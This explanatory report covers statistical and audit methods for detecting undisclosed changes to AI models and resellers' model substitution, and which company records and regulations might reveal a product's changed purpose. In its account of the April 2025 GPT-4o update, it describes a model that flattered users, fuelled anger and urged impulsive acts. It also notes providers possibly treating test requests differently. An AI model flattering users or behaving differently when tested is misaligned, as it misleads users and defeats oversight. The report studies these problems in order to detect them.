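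Researchers could get better evidence by asking a chatbot the same everyday questions every month for several years, including many with no obvious commercial side, such as how to sleep better or settle an argument with a sister. Reviewers who don't know the date of each answer could record how often it mentions something to buy and whether it covers the free remedies. A steady rise in product mentions would show that the chatbot had become more commercial, but not that advertising was the cause. To establish the cause, investigators would need to see what OpenAI measures when it decides whether to release a change, and whether advertising revenue is one of those measures.

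## Can outsiders detect a change?

By the summer of 2023, many heavy users of ChatGPT were convinced that it had got worse. Some believed OpenAI had cut its quality to save money, which the company denied. In a paper that July, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) put the same questions to the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Their best-known result was that GPT-4 correctly labelled 97.6% of 500 numbers as prime or not prime in March but only 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

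But all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100% without doing any arithmetic. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this objection in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023). When they tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, the March version called almost all of these prime too, while the June version called almost everything composite. In their view, neither version was really checking divisors, so the test had measured which answer GPT-4 gave when it guessed rather than its ability to identify primes, and further training had probably flipped that guess.

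In a revised edition, Chen and colleagues added 500 composite numbers of their own. On this balanced set, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, about the level of chance, and in June it answered "composite" 99.7% of the time. The March score seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor because the two teams used different numbers. Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random, and most random composites are divisible by 2, 3 or 5, which is easy to spot. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30.

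Most of the fall came from GPT-4 no longer following the prompt's instruction to think step by step. Its answers averaged 638 characters in March and four in June. Without that instruction, the March version got 59.6% right and the June version 51.0%, a gap of 9 percentage points instead of 33. GPT-3.5 meanwhile improved from 49.6% to 76.2%.

A change in a model's behavior can still hurt users, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged. Chen and colleagues compared two versions that OpenAI had labelled with different dates. Someone who suspects an unannounced change has a harder problem, because she doesn't know whether there are two versions to compare.

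### Change detection as a hypothesis test

A tester assumes that nothing has changed, then works out how surprising the new answers would be if that were true. Suppose she asks a model to answer "heads" or "tails", and it picks "heads" 50% of the time before an update and 60% of the time after. She can't see these percentages, so she has to estimate them from samples of answers.

She calculates z by dividing the difference between her two samples by its standard error, which is roughly how much that difference would vary by chance. By convention, she reports a change if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which happens 5% of the time even when the model hasn't changed.

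| Answers collected before and after | Share of "heads" | Standard error | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | 50%, then 60% | 7.0 points | 1.4 |
| 1,000 and 1,000 | 50%, then 60% | 2.2 points | 4.5 |

The standard error here is the square root of 0.55 × 0.45 × 2/n, where 0.55 is the share of "heads" in the two samples combined and n is the number of answers in each. With 100 answers in each sample, the tester misses the change, and if she repeated the test many times, she would miss a change of this size about seven times in ten. With 1,000 in each, she would almost always catch it.

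Detecting a smaller change takes far more answers. If the share of "heads" moved only from 50% to 51%, she would need about 19,000 answers on each side for z to reach 1.96. With a million on each side, even a move from 50% to 50.2% would be statistically significant, although no user would notice it.

Repeating the test also produces false alarms. A tester who runs it every day at the 5% threshold will get about 18 a year (365 × 0.05) from a model that never changes. If she raises the threshold for z to about 3.8, she can expect one false alarm in 20 years, but she needs more answers to catch the same change. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as a trade-off between false alarms and delay. The tester decides how many false alarms she can tolerate, then looks for the method that catches a real change soonest. One old method adds up small daily deviations,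 so a modest shift eventually sets off the alarm even if it never stands out on any single day.

### Cheap tests of a served model

Daily testing with full sets of exam questions soon becomes expensive. DailyBench, a public project that tested five models four times a day, ended after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes that project and proposes a check that needs only one token of output. In February 2026, Chauvin and colleagues published a follow-up method that works from text alone. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) presents a test for customers who buy access to a model through a reseller.

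| Method | What the tester needs | Cost | Result in controlled tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | An endpoint that returns log probabilities | $0.14 a year for hourly checks | AUC of 0.915 |
| Border inputs | Text replies | $2.20 a year for hourly checks | AUC of 0.9 |
| Comparison with a reference | Text replies from the reseller and from a trusted source | $0.003 to $0.048 per check, plus $0.06 to $0.96 once to record the reference | Over 99.5% correct decisions for each of four models |

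AUC measures how well a method separates changed models from unchanged ones, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. An AUC of 0.9 means that the method scores a randomly chosen changed model higher than a randomly chosen unchanged one 90% of the time. The share of alarms that are correct may not be 90%, because it also depends on how often models change.

### Log-probability tracking

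Before a model produces a token, it gives every possible token a probability. A tester who sees only text needs hundreds of answers to estimate the probability of "heads", but some providers return it with every reply as a log probability. In the "heads" example, a log probability of −0.69 means 50%, and −0.51 means 60%.

Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x" and ask for one token, along with the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens. These numbers vary slightly even when the model hasn't changed, partly because the provider batches each request with other customers' requests. The researchers therefore collect several replies from each period, average the log probability of each token, and measure how much the averages differ between periods.

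Suppose the log probability of "Hello" moves from −1.20 to −1.35 and that of "Hi" from −2.10 to −2.05. The average movement is 0.10. To find out whether chance could explain it, the tester mixes the old and new replies, splits them at random into two groups, and measures the difference again. She does this 1,000 times. If only three of the random splits produce a difference of 0.10 or more, chance is an unlikely explanation.

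In controlled tests on 290 altered copies of five small models, the method could detect a single step of further training. It did less well with LoRA, a kind of training that takes less computing power and changes the weights much less. The largest of these models had eight billion parameters, so the tests give little evidence of how well the method works on the biggest commercial models.

Researchers checked 189 live endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They didn't know when the models had really changed, so they used a strict threshold, counting a change only when the measured difference rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They still found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. All but three affected models with downloadable weights, which customers might expect to be the most stable.

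The researchers found no changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, but two on the four endpoints they watched on Microsoft's Azure, including one on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The OpenAI result is good but not conclusive evidence that the company left those models alone. The researchers observed the 19 endpoints for a combined 6.9 years. If each endpoint changed once every two or three years on average, they would have had about a 1 in 20 chance of seeing no change. With longer monitoring, outsiders could check quite closely whether a company keeps its promise not to alter a pinned version.

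The researchers asked some providers about the changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, although Nebius said it made changes regularly. At another provider, Chutes, the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the software converts numbers to text. The alarm was correct, but the change was unrelated to the product's purpose.

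The method requires log probabilities, which providers don't have to supply. On OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, only 23% of the 710 endpoints that answered a test request returned them. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which makes each check more expensive. The requirement doesn't apply on OpenAI's own service. Because the method uses only the first token, it could also miss a change that only makes answers shorter.

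### Border inputs

Software that calls a model can usually set its temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. At a temperature of zero, the model should always give the most likely token. But for a few prompts, two tokens are almost exactly tied, and tiny variations in the computation decide which one appears. Chauvin and colleagues call these prompts border inputs.

Prompts that leave a model's most likely next tokens tied are useful for detecting changes because even a very small change to the model can break the tie. Mathematical analysis shows that as the temperature approaches zero, these prompts become extremely sensitive to changes, while prompts with one clear winner become almost useless.

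To find border inputs, the tester sends many very short prompts three times each and keeps those that get more than one answer. She then sends each of these 50 times to record how often each answer normally appears. For each later check, she sends five border inputs three times each. If a prompt has two equally likely answers, it will get the same answer all three times in a quarter of checks. All five prompts will do so in only about one check in 1,000, so if that happens, the model has probably changed.

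The team watched 53 live endpoints for 23 days and flagged eight lasting changes. That is about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the log-probability study, although the two studies watched different endpoints and used different thresholds. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of the eight. On 29 January 2026 the company redirected requests for a Mistral model with seven billion parameters to a newer one with 14 billion. The test had detected a difference but could not identify its cause.

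On average, the monitored endpoints charged $1.20 per million output tokens, compared with $10 for GPT-6 Sol, so the study provides little evidence about the most expensive models. The researchers required the pattern to hold for four days before and after each change, which would exclude a fault that lasted an afternoon. In a later search, they found border inputs on 78% of 131 endpoints. The method failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the researchers couldn't see the first token the model produced.

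### Models bought through a reseller

Resellers, also called relays, pass customers' requests to models run by other companies. A dishonest reseller can advertise an expensive model and use a cheaper one. Miao and colleagues check for this by asking the model five questions, each with a short list of options, such as colours or numbers. Models tend to choose some options more often than others, and those options differ between models.

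The tester asks the official provider each question 1,000 times and records how often each answer appears. She then asks the reseller each question 50 times and compares the frequencies. A chi-squared test on the counts gives a p-value for each question, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if both sources behave the same way.

She then combines the five p-values using a method from Miao and colleagues that lets one very informative question outweigh four uninformative ones. If one question gives 0.001 and the other four give 0.5, the average is 0.4, which would not suggest a change. The method gives 0.005, well below the usual threshold of 0.05.

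The test covered 16 models, each standing in for each of the others, for a total of 240 combinations. It distinguished honest service from substitution well, even between models from the same company. But it can also reject a reseller that is using the right model. Small differences in settings, such as a neutral system prompt or a shorter limit on replies, led to rejection in up to 31% of checks on Claude Sonnet 5.5. Large differences always led to rejection for GPT-6 Sol, but some never did for Claude Sonnet 5.5 or DeepSeek Flash. A reseller can therefore change a model's instructions and still pass.

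The stored reference can also go out of date. If the official provider updates its model under the same name, an honest reseller may look dishonest until the tester records a new reference. The method also helps only when there is a trusted source to compare with, and someone who suspects that OpenAI has changed ChatGPT can't buy a trusted copy of last month's version from anyone else.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audited live resellers, which Miao and colleagues did not do. One service charged OpenAI's full price for GPT-5 while its answers matched GLM-4-9B, a small model with downloadable weights. This comes closer to showing whose interests a service puts first than anything in the monitoring studies. Much of that evidence comes from the price list, because a customer who pays for one model and gets a much cheaper one clearly loses, and the seller gains.

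### Staged releases and personalised answers

Companies often give a new version to a small share of users first, which makes the change harder to detect. Suppose the old model picks "heads" 50% of the time and the new one picks it 60% of the time. If the provider sends 10% of requests to the new model, the overall share of heads rises only to 51%. To detect that difference, a tester would need about 19,000 answers from before the change and another 19,000 from after it.

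*API-TAIL* (2026), a study from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, uses a different method to detect when a provider sends a few requests to another model. A change of settings tends to make all of a model's replies slightly more or less typical, but this kind of substitution leaves most replies normal and makes a few look very unlikely to have come from the advertised model. The method looks for those few. In tests on real replies and artificial mixtures, it detected substitution even when it was rare, using a small number of requests.

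If the provider assigns the new version by account, sending more requests from one account tests only the version that account gets. If 5% of accounts have the new version, there is about a 36% chance that none of a tester's 20 accounts has it. With 60 accounts, the chance falls below 5%.

Personalisation makes comparison even harder, because a chatbot that remembers its users may not have a single normal pattern of answers. Two people can get different advice from the same model because one mentioned a bad back last winter. A tester could keep several accounts with fixed histories and compare each with its own past answers. But every test conversation may become part of the account's history, so she would have to delete each conversation or turn memory off. Invented accounts, like the 91 in the advertising audit, also can't reproduce years of real use.

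The cheap tests also examine developer endpoints, not consumer apps. Chat apps generally don't let users see log probabilities or set the temperature. OpenAI could change how ChatGPT uses a model without changing the model developers get. To test an app, outsiders have to ask ordinary questions many times and judge the answers.

A provider might also recognise test requests and treat them differently from ordinary ones. Miao and colleagues list this among the problems they haven't solved. Chauvin and colleagues argue that being caught doing this would damage a provider's reputation more than an unannounced update would, which is a reasonable argument but doesn't rule it out. The risk mainly makes clean results less reliable, because testers may have seen something other than what customers get. A detected change is still good evidence, since a provider that wants to look stable has no reason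 to create one for testers to find. Testers can reduce the risk by sending questions that real customers ask from ordinary accounts, but they then lose much of the saving that made these methods attractive.

### Comparing policy texts

Selling the fractions list would not change the homework assistant's answers, but outsiders might learn of the sale from the company's written terms. To trace how such documents change, Tao and colleagues collected 74 versions of AI companies' privacy policies, up to August 2025, mostly from the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. The study covers 11 providers, but all 74 versions come from nine of them. For Google and Meta, the researchers included only the supplements about AI, because the main policies cover each company's whole business.

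The researchers split each version into sentences and ignored those that appeared unchanged in the next version. A program then paired each remaining old sentence with the most similar unused new one. If the similarity was above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the program marked the old sentence as modified, and otherwise as deleted. New sentences without a match counted as additions. This produced 3,463 edits. Two of the researchers sorted them by subject and agreed 92.8% of the time before discussing the rest.

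People have to read the edits because a program that scores how similar two sentences are doesn't measure how important the change is. "We do not use your chats for advertising" and "We use your chats for advertising" score about 0.9 out of 1, so the program would record a modest revision. It could record five additions for a harmless paragraph about a new office.

The edits most often concerned what data the company itself collects, and some weakened earlier commitments. Mistral wrote that it used "best practices" to filter personal data out of its training material, then changed this to "good practices". In May 2025, it also deleted a statement that it made commercially reasonable efforts to remove identifying details from data before training. Mistral may still be making those efforts, but users can no longer hold it to the statement.

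Tao and colleagues compared the dates of policy revisions with 18 events and concluded that product releases and action by regulators were the main causes. OpenAI explained its use of data for training more fully about a month after Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in March 2023. xAI added a section for Europeans nearly three months after the Irish regulator went to court over X's use of Europeans' data to train Grok. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers acknowledge that they found only correlation. The connection with product releases is particularly hard to judge, because a company that launches something every month will inevitably revise its policy within a few weeks of a launch.

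A sentence that seems to have been deleted may also just have moved. In February 2025 xAI moved its text on European privacy rights to a separate addendum, and Mistral moved its definitions to another document. A program that compares only the main policies would record both changes as deletions. The archive also has gaps, so it may never capture a version that was online for a few days. Above all, comparing policies would miss a company that sold its pupils' data without mentioning it, and a broader clause may describe something the company already did or never does.

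### Open Terms Archive

A study like this examines past changes, while Open Terms Archive checks documents continuously. Its *Main concepts* explains that the software downloads each document several times a day, picks out the terms, and removes menus, pictures and details that change constantly, such as tracking codes in links. If the remaining text differs from the last version, the software records a new one. It also keeps the original pages so that volunteers can correct extraction mistakes later.

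Open Terms Archive says its current collection for major AI providers, which supplies data to a research group at the University of Bremen, has covered 56 documents from 12 services since 11 November 2025. Its larger, volunteer-run collection, *Generative AI Contrib*, began in September 2023 and lists 141 documents from 48 services. The software checks both collections twice a day, so it can usually date a change to within about 12 hours. It can detect changes to help pages that companies don't announce by email, but only after a contributor has noticed the page and added it to the list.

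Terms also differ from country to country. *Trends in AI data collection by Big Tech and regulatory responses* (Naidu, 2026) describes how the archive's records showed this in 2025, when LinkedIn extended its use of profiles and public posts for AI training from the United States to the EU, the UK, Canada and other places, with an opt-out. A monitor that read only the European terms would have dated LinkedIn's change much too late for an American user. It could also have missed Meta's use of AI chats for adverts, because Meta left out the EU.

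### From a change to a purpose

| Method | That something changed | What changed | Why | For whose benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same questions to two versions | Yes, with enough answers | The behaviour tested | No | No |
| Log probabilities or border inputs | Yes, even if tiny | No | No | No |
| Comparison with a trusted reference | A difference from the reference | Sometimes the likeliest substitute | No | Only with other evidence, such as prices |
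| Comparison of policy texts | Yes, in the wording | The exact sentences | Sometimes a plausible cause | Sometimes a new use or recipient, but not whether the company acts on it |
| Repeated advertising audits | Yes, in the adverts | Which accounts see which adverts | No | Who pays for adverts, but not whether answers favour them |

The methods that detect the smallest changes reveal the least about a product's purpose. A log-probability test can react to a single training step or to new hardware, and the result looks much the same to the tester either way. Someone who compares a hundred of the homework assistant's hints from March and June would miss a tiny change, but might notice that the June hints stop short of the step a child needs.

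The smaller tests are therefore useful for deciding when to look more closely. If one suggests a change, a tester can repeat a larger set of questions, read the provider's changelog and check whether its terms changed in the same week. Each check can make one explanation more likely, but how much more likely depends on how often the same signs appear when nothing is wrong.

Suppose outsiders detect 100 changes in services like the homework assistant, and five of them reflect a new purpose. A detected change alone then has a 5% chance of reflecting a new purpose. Suppose also that the company adds a clause about commercial partners within a week in three of those five cases and, by coincidence, in about five of the other 95. If a tester finds both a change and a new clause, the chance of a new purpose rises to three in eight, or about 38%. That would justify questioning the company, but an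 accusation would still be wrong more often than right.

These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, because outsiders seldom learn what caused the changes they find. In the two studies of live endpoints, the researchers could match only one of the 45 suspected changes directly to a public explanation. More sensitive tests would find more unexplained changes. Explaining them requires information from inside the company, including the results of the internal tests it ran before the release.

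## What companies can see, and what regulators can demand

A company knows things about its updates that no outside test can show, such as what it trained the model to do, how the new version did in internal tests and why managers released it. In 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered people, withdrew it within days, and then described this kind of evidence in unusual detail.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

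OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model answers a prompt, the company scores the answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, which measure things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. For this update, the company added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

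An extra signal can change which answer scores higher. In a made-up example, an honest answer scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.4 on users' approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval makes up 20% of the total, the honest answer wins by 0.80 to 0.66. If approval makes up 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.70. OpenAI hasn't published its real weights. The update also included changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

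OpenAI had already admitted in a shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. Someone may press thumbs-up when a chatbot praises a bad business plan, and regret it months later.

Before the release, OpenAI had several kinds of evidence about the new version:

| Internal evidence | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Training plan | A new reward for answers that users liked |
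| Tests on fixed sets of questions | Generally good results, but no test for flattery |
| Safety tests | No reason to stop the release, though they looked mostly for harm by malicious users |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the new version |
| Comments from expert testers | Some said that its behaviour felt slightly off |

The testers' comments contained a warning, though they didn't name flattery as the problem and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, but had not included it in its pre-release checks. It chose to rely on good test results over a few testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

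Testers' doubts are easier to judge in hindsight. Testers may often feel that something is off about a model that turns out to be fine, and OpenAI hasn't said how often this happens. The training plan was a clearer clue. Anyone who knew that the company had started rewarding the model for users' approval could have predicted more flattery and asked for a test of it.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. It had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was validating people's doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. It edited the system prompt that night to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

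Afterwards OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to block a release over problems with behaviour or personality, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement and the user trials look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early, and to announce subtle updates along with their known limitations. Its release notes now list small changes in style. Outsiders can check these announcements, but not whether a tester's objection has ever stopped a release.

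OpenAI's accounts describe the model's flattery as an unintended fault in an update meant to make its personality more intuitive. Nothing the company published suggests that it was trying to increase revenue. But the update did shift the model from helping people towards pleasing them, and a product's purpose can drift without anyone planning it. The user trials measured usage patterns as well as ratings, so an investigator would want to know how much a rise in usage counted in the decision to release the update.

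### Grok's altered instructions

In May 2025 Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa on X. Its developer, xAI, blamed an unauthorised edit to Grok's system prompt, made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, according to VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. xAI said the edit directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

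Engadget reported in *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* that whoever made the edit had bypassed xAI's review process. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources. This time the company promised stricter checks on edits and a team to watch for bad answers around the clock. It also began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site.

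The useful record here is the prompt's edit history, which can show within minutes who changed which words and when. Test results would not have helped, because the edit skipped the tests. The prompt's wording can also reveal a purpose more directly than any statistic, because anyone who reads an instruction to steer people towards one political answer, or one airline, can see what it is meant to do.

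Publishing prompts works only if the published text is the text in use. In July 2025 xAI blamed a series of antisemitic replies on wording in Grok's prompt, and Willison found that part of this wording had never appeared in the published history. He suggested that xAI publish each new prompt automatically instead of by hand. Outsiders could not discover the gap until xAI quoted the missing words, but an auditor with access to xAI's systems could have compared the two texts at any time.

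### Degraded answers at Anthropic

InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes three bugs that Anthropic found after complaints that Claude's answers had got worse in August and September 2025. One was a routing error, which peaked on 31 August. Another was a wrong setting on some servers, which corrupted answers from three models. The third was a fault in the software that translates code for Google's chips, which affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

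The routing error began on 5 August, according to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), and the company thanked users whose detailed reports helped it isolate the bugs. Its own tests missed them, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Willison's *Anthropic* (2025) notes that the company's privacy rules also restricted engineers' access to conversations that users had not sent in as feedback. Restrictions like these will delay the discovery of some faults.

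Many users suspected that Anthropic had reduced quality on purpose. Anthropic replied that it never does so because of demand, time of day or server load. Its detailed explanation makes this believable, but customers had to trust the company. An auditor could have tested the claim by comparing the settings on Anthropic's servers at busy and quiet hours.

A second episode shows why such a check can matter. In spring 2026 people complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had become less capable. The company again found three causes, which it set out in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*:

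| Change in 2026 | Kind of change | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March: default reasoning effort falls from high to medium, to make replies faster | Deliberate, with a notice in the product | Reversed it on 7 April |
| 26 March: the agent repeatedly loses its earlier reasoning in sessions that users resume | Bug | Fixed it on 10 April |
| 16 April: the system prompt tells the agent to write less | Deliberate, with an unexpected effect on quality | Removed it on 20 April |

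To users, these changes looked like one vague decline in quality. Only Anthropic could tell that a choice about speed had overlapped with a bug. None of the changes affected the service that developers use to reach the models, so statistical tests of that service would have missed them. Anthropic's own tests also missed the effect of the new instruction for several weeks, until a broader set showed a 3% drop on one measure. The company now runs a broad set of tests for every change to Claude Code's system prompt.

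### Change plans for medical AI

Makers of AI medical devices in the United States can get approval in advance for changes they plan to make. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must authorise many such devices before sale, and a significant change would normally need a new submission. Since December 2022, a federal law has let the FDA approve planned changes together with the device, through a predetermined change control plan. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends three components for these plans, and the August 2025 edition recommends the same three.

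The manufacturer first lists a small number of specific changes, then explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update for each one. The test data must be separate from the training data, and the manufacturer sets the pass marks beforehand. Finally, it assesses the risks of each change and of all the changes together. If an update misses its pass mark and the manufacturer can't trace the failure to something outside the plan, it records the failure and doesn't release the update.

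Suppose a hospital monitor detects 92% of crises, and its maker plans to retrain it to give fewer false alarms. The plan allows detection to fall by at most three percentage points, to 89%. The new version catches 91% of the 1,000 crises in the test data. The maker can be 95% confident that the true rate is above 89.5%, so the update passes. If the test had covered only 200 crises, the same 91% would have let the maker be 95% confident only that the true rate was above 87.7%, and the update would have failed.

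The FDA illustrates the boundary with hypothetical devices:

| Device | Allowed under the plan | Needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Patient monitor | Fewer false alarms, with detection inside the agreed margin | A claim that it predicts a crisis before the onset |
| Skin lesion software for doctors | Use on more phones that meet the camera specification | A version for patients |
| Software that checks feeding tubes on X-rays | Better detection of misplaced tubes | Detecting collapsed lungs on the same X-rays |
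| Ventilator software | Retraining for one group of patients, tested as planned | The same retraining, tested against a different standard |

Several of the changes in the right-hand column would give the device a new purpose or a new kind of user, so the plan limits one form of purpose drift. A maker that ignores its plan can face seizure of the device or a court order. The FDA recommends that the label state that the device has a plan and that updates may change how it performs.

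The plan concerns safety and effectiveness, but the way the maker earns money can change without affecting either. If skin clinics began paying the maker for each patient the lesion software sent them, the software could still pass every accuracy test. According to *AEGIS*, a paper on oversight of medical AI after its release, the FDA's database of adverse events also can't capture gradual degradation, because such degradation doesn't count as a reportable event.

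### Whether a general assistant could have such a plan

A change plan suits a device with one function and a measurable result. OpenAI's April update combined several changes and affected conversations on every subject, so a short list of specific modifications could hardly have described it.

An update to a language model can change its answers outside the scope that its developers declare. In the experiments in *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026), training on medicine also changed about a tenth of a model's answers on law, while accuracy stayed the same on average. For example, the old model might answer 800 of 1,000 legal questions correctly. If the update changes 100 answers, correcting 50 and spoiling 50, the score is still 800. A test that counts only correct answers would not show that the model now gives wrong advice on 50 questions it used to get right.

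A plan also needs a clear standard. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that companies that serve models online don't define expected behaviour in a way that lets customers test updates against it. The paper proposes that customers write their own rules with measurable thresholds and adopt an update only if it passes. That could work for the homework company, but not for a parent. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public statement of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025, but the company had no release test for it.

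The FDA is still deciding how to treat medical devices that use generative AI. In August it asked for comments on them (FDA, 2026) and received hundreds, as Reuter reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026). One difficulty is that developers increasingly use language models to judge other models' answers. A judge model that rated flattering answers highly would have approved the April update. The guidance on change plans sets no thresholds for validating such judges, according to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026).

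Developers could make plans easier to write by allowing fewer kinds of change. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) describes a credit-assessment agent that can change only the software around its model. The developer can document the permitted edits and the rule for accepting them before anyone uses the agent. Changes planned in this way would not be substantial modifications under the EU's AI Act. However, a chatbot company that kept its model fixed would soon fall behind its rivals.

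A partial plan seems more realistic for a general assistant. The company could name a few properties that every update must preserve, such as recognising a crisis and not favouring advertisers, and publish the scores needed to pass. This would still miss harms nobody had thought of, and a plan from early 2025 might well have left out flattery. So the plan should also require a fresh review whenever the company adds a reward signal or changes the measures it uses to approve releases. In April 2025, that rule would have required a review of the thumbs-up data before anyone knew what harm it would do.

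### What current rules cover

American state laws on advanced AI deal mainly with disasters. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. These incidents include deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model, and deception by a model if it makes a catastrophe more likely. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. When a developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must also publish a short report that includes the model's intended uses.

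New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The act covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day and is the first state law to require yearly independent audits, which start in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

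Once the EU's postponed rules for high-risk AI systems apply, providers will have to monitor how these systems perform after release and report serious incidents, but a general assistant usually isn't high-risk. Providers of general models have separate duties under EU law, which have applied to new models since August 2025. They must keep technical documentation that includes "what the model is designed to optimise for", and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. Few other rules come so close to requiring a written record of a model's purpose. Providers of the most powerful models must also report serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to health.

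The FTC can go further than any of these, because it can demand internal documents and testimony when it suspects unfair or deceptive practices. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It asked about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

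Outside auditors may soon have regular access. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire them by 31 December 2026 under a voluntary accord with the White House, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until a month later, on 31 January 2027.

### What each regime would have disclosed about GPT-4o

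None of these arrangements covered the April 2025 update. The comparison below assumes that all of them did and that GPT-4o was large enough for the state laws to apply. The second assumption is uncertain because OpenAI never published how much computing power it used.

| Regime | Likely disclosure | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A short report with the intended uses, if the update was a substantial modification; no incident report | The public | At release |
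| New York's RAISE Act | No incident report | Nobody | Never |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The missing test for flattery, if the audit covered everyday behaviour | The auditor | At the next yearly audit |
| EU duties for general models | The new reward signal, if the documentation was up to date; an incident report only if OpenAI linked the update to serious harm | The AI Office | On request, or after OpenAI made the link |
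| EU monitoring of high-risk systems | Nothing, for a general assistant | Nobody | Never |
| FTC demand | Potentially the training plan, test results, testers' comments and release decision | FTC staff | After an investigation began |
| White House accord | Weak release checks, if the standards covered them | The auditor | At the next audit |

On 2 May, a week after the release, OpenAI voluntarily published an account that gave the public more information, and sooner, than any of these rules would have required. But it did so after the fault had become obvious, and a company has much less reason to explain a change that nobody has complained about.

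The state laws would reveal even less about new uses of data or new sources of income. If the homework company sold its list of pupils who struggle with fractions, no catastrophe would have occurred, so it would have no incident to report. The company is also far too small for these laws to cover. European data protection law would still require it to tell families. In the United States, the FTC might still act, but only if the agency learned of the sale.

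A new revenue goal is even harder to detect. If the company kept whichever system prompt led to the most bookings, no one new would receive the families' data, and every hint might be correct. The EU's documentation duty falls mainly on the provider of the underlying model, which would have had no part in the decision. If the company were publicly traded, its investors might learn about the booking income from an annual report without parents being told.

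A company could supply the missing record by briefly noting, for each release, what it rewarded in training, which measures it used to decide on the release, and whether anyone new would pay for or receive something as a result. Regulators and auditors could ask for this record. The company would need to tell users plainly only when an entry showed a change in whose interests the product serves.

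### Trade secrets, cost and too many reports

Companies have fair reasons not to publish everything. The exact weights of reward signals are valuable to competitors, and full details of a safety filter help people evade it. The FDA reviews the whole change plan but leaves trade secrets out of the public summary. Similarly, OpenAI's account of the April update named the new reward signal without giving its weight. These concerns justify limiting what the public sees, but they are poor reasons to withhold the same facts from a regulator that must keep them confidential. Users would still have to trust that the regulator reads what companies submit.

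Cost is a stronger objection to full change plans. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that badly judged rules could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment, though it also accepts that rules can be too loose. Anthropic has said that the FTC's inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Waiting for approval of every chatbot update would also delay repairs. OpenAI could edit its system prompt on a Sunday night in April 2025 because it didn't need anyone's permission. Keeping a record of each release would cost far less, because large developers already run the tests and hold the meetings that the record would describe.

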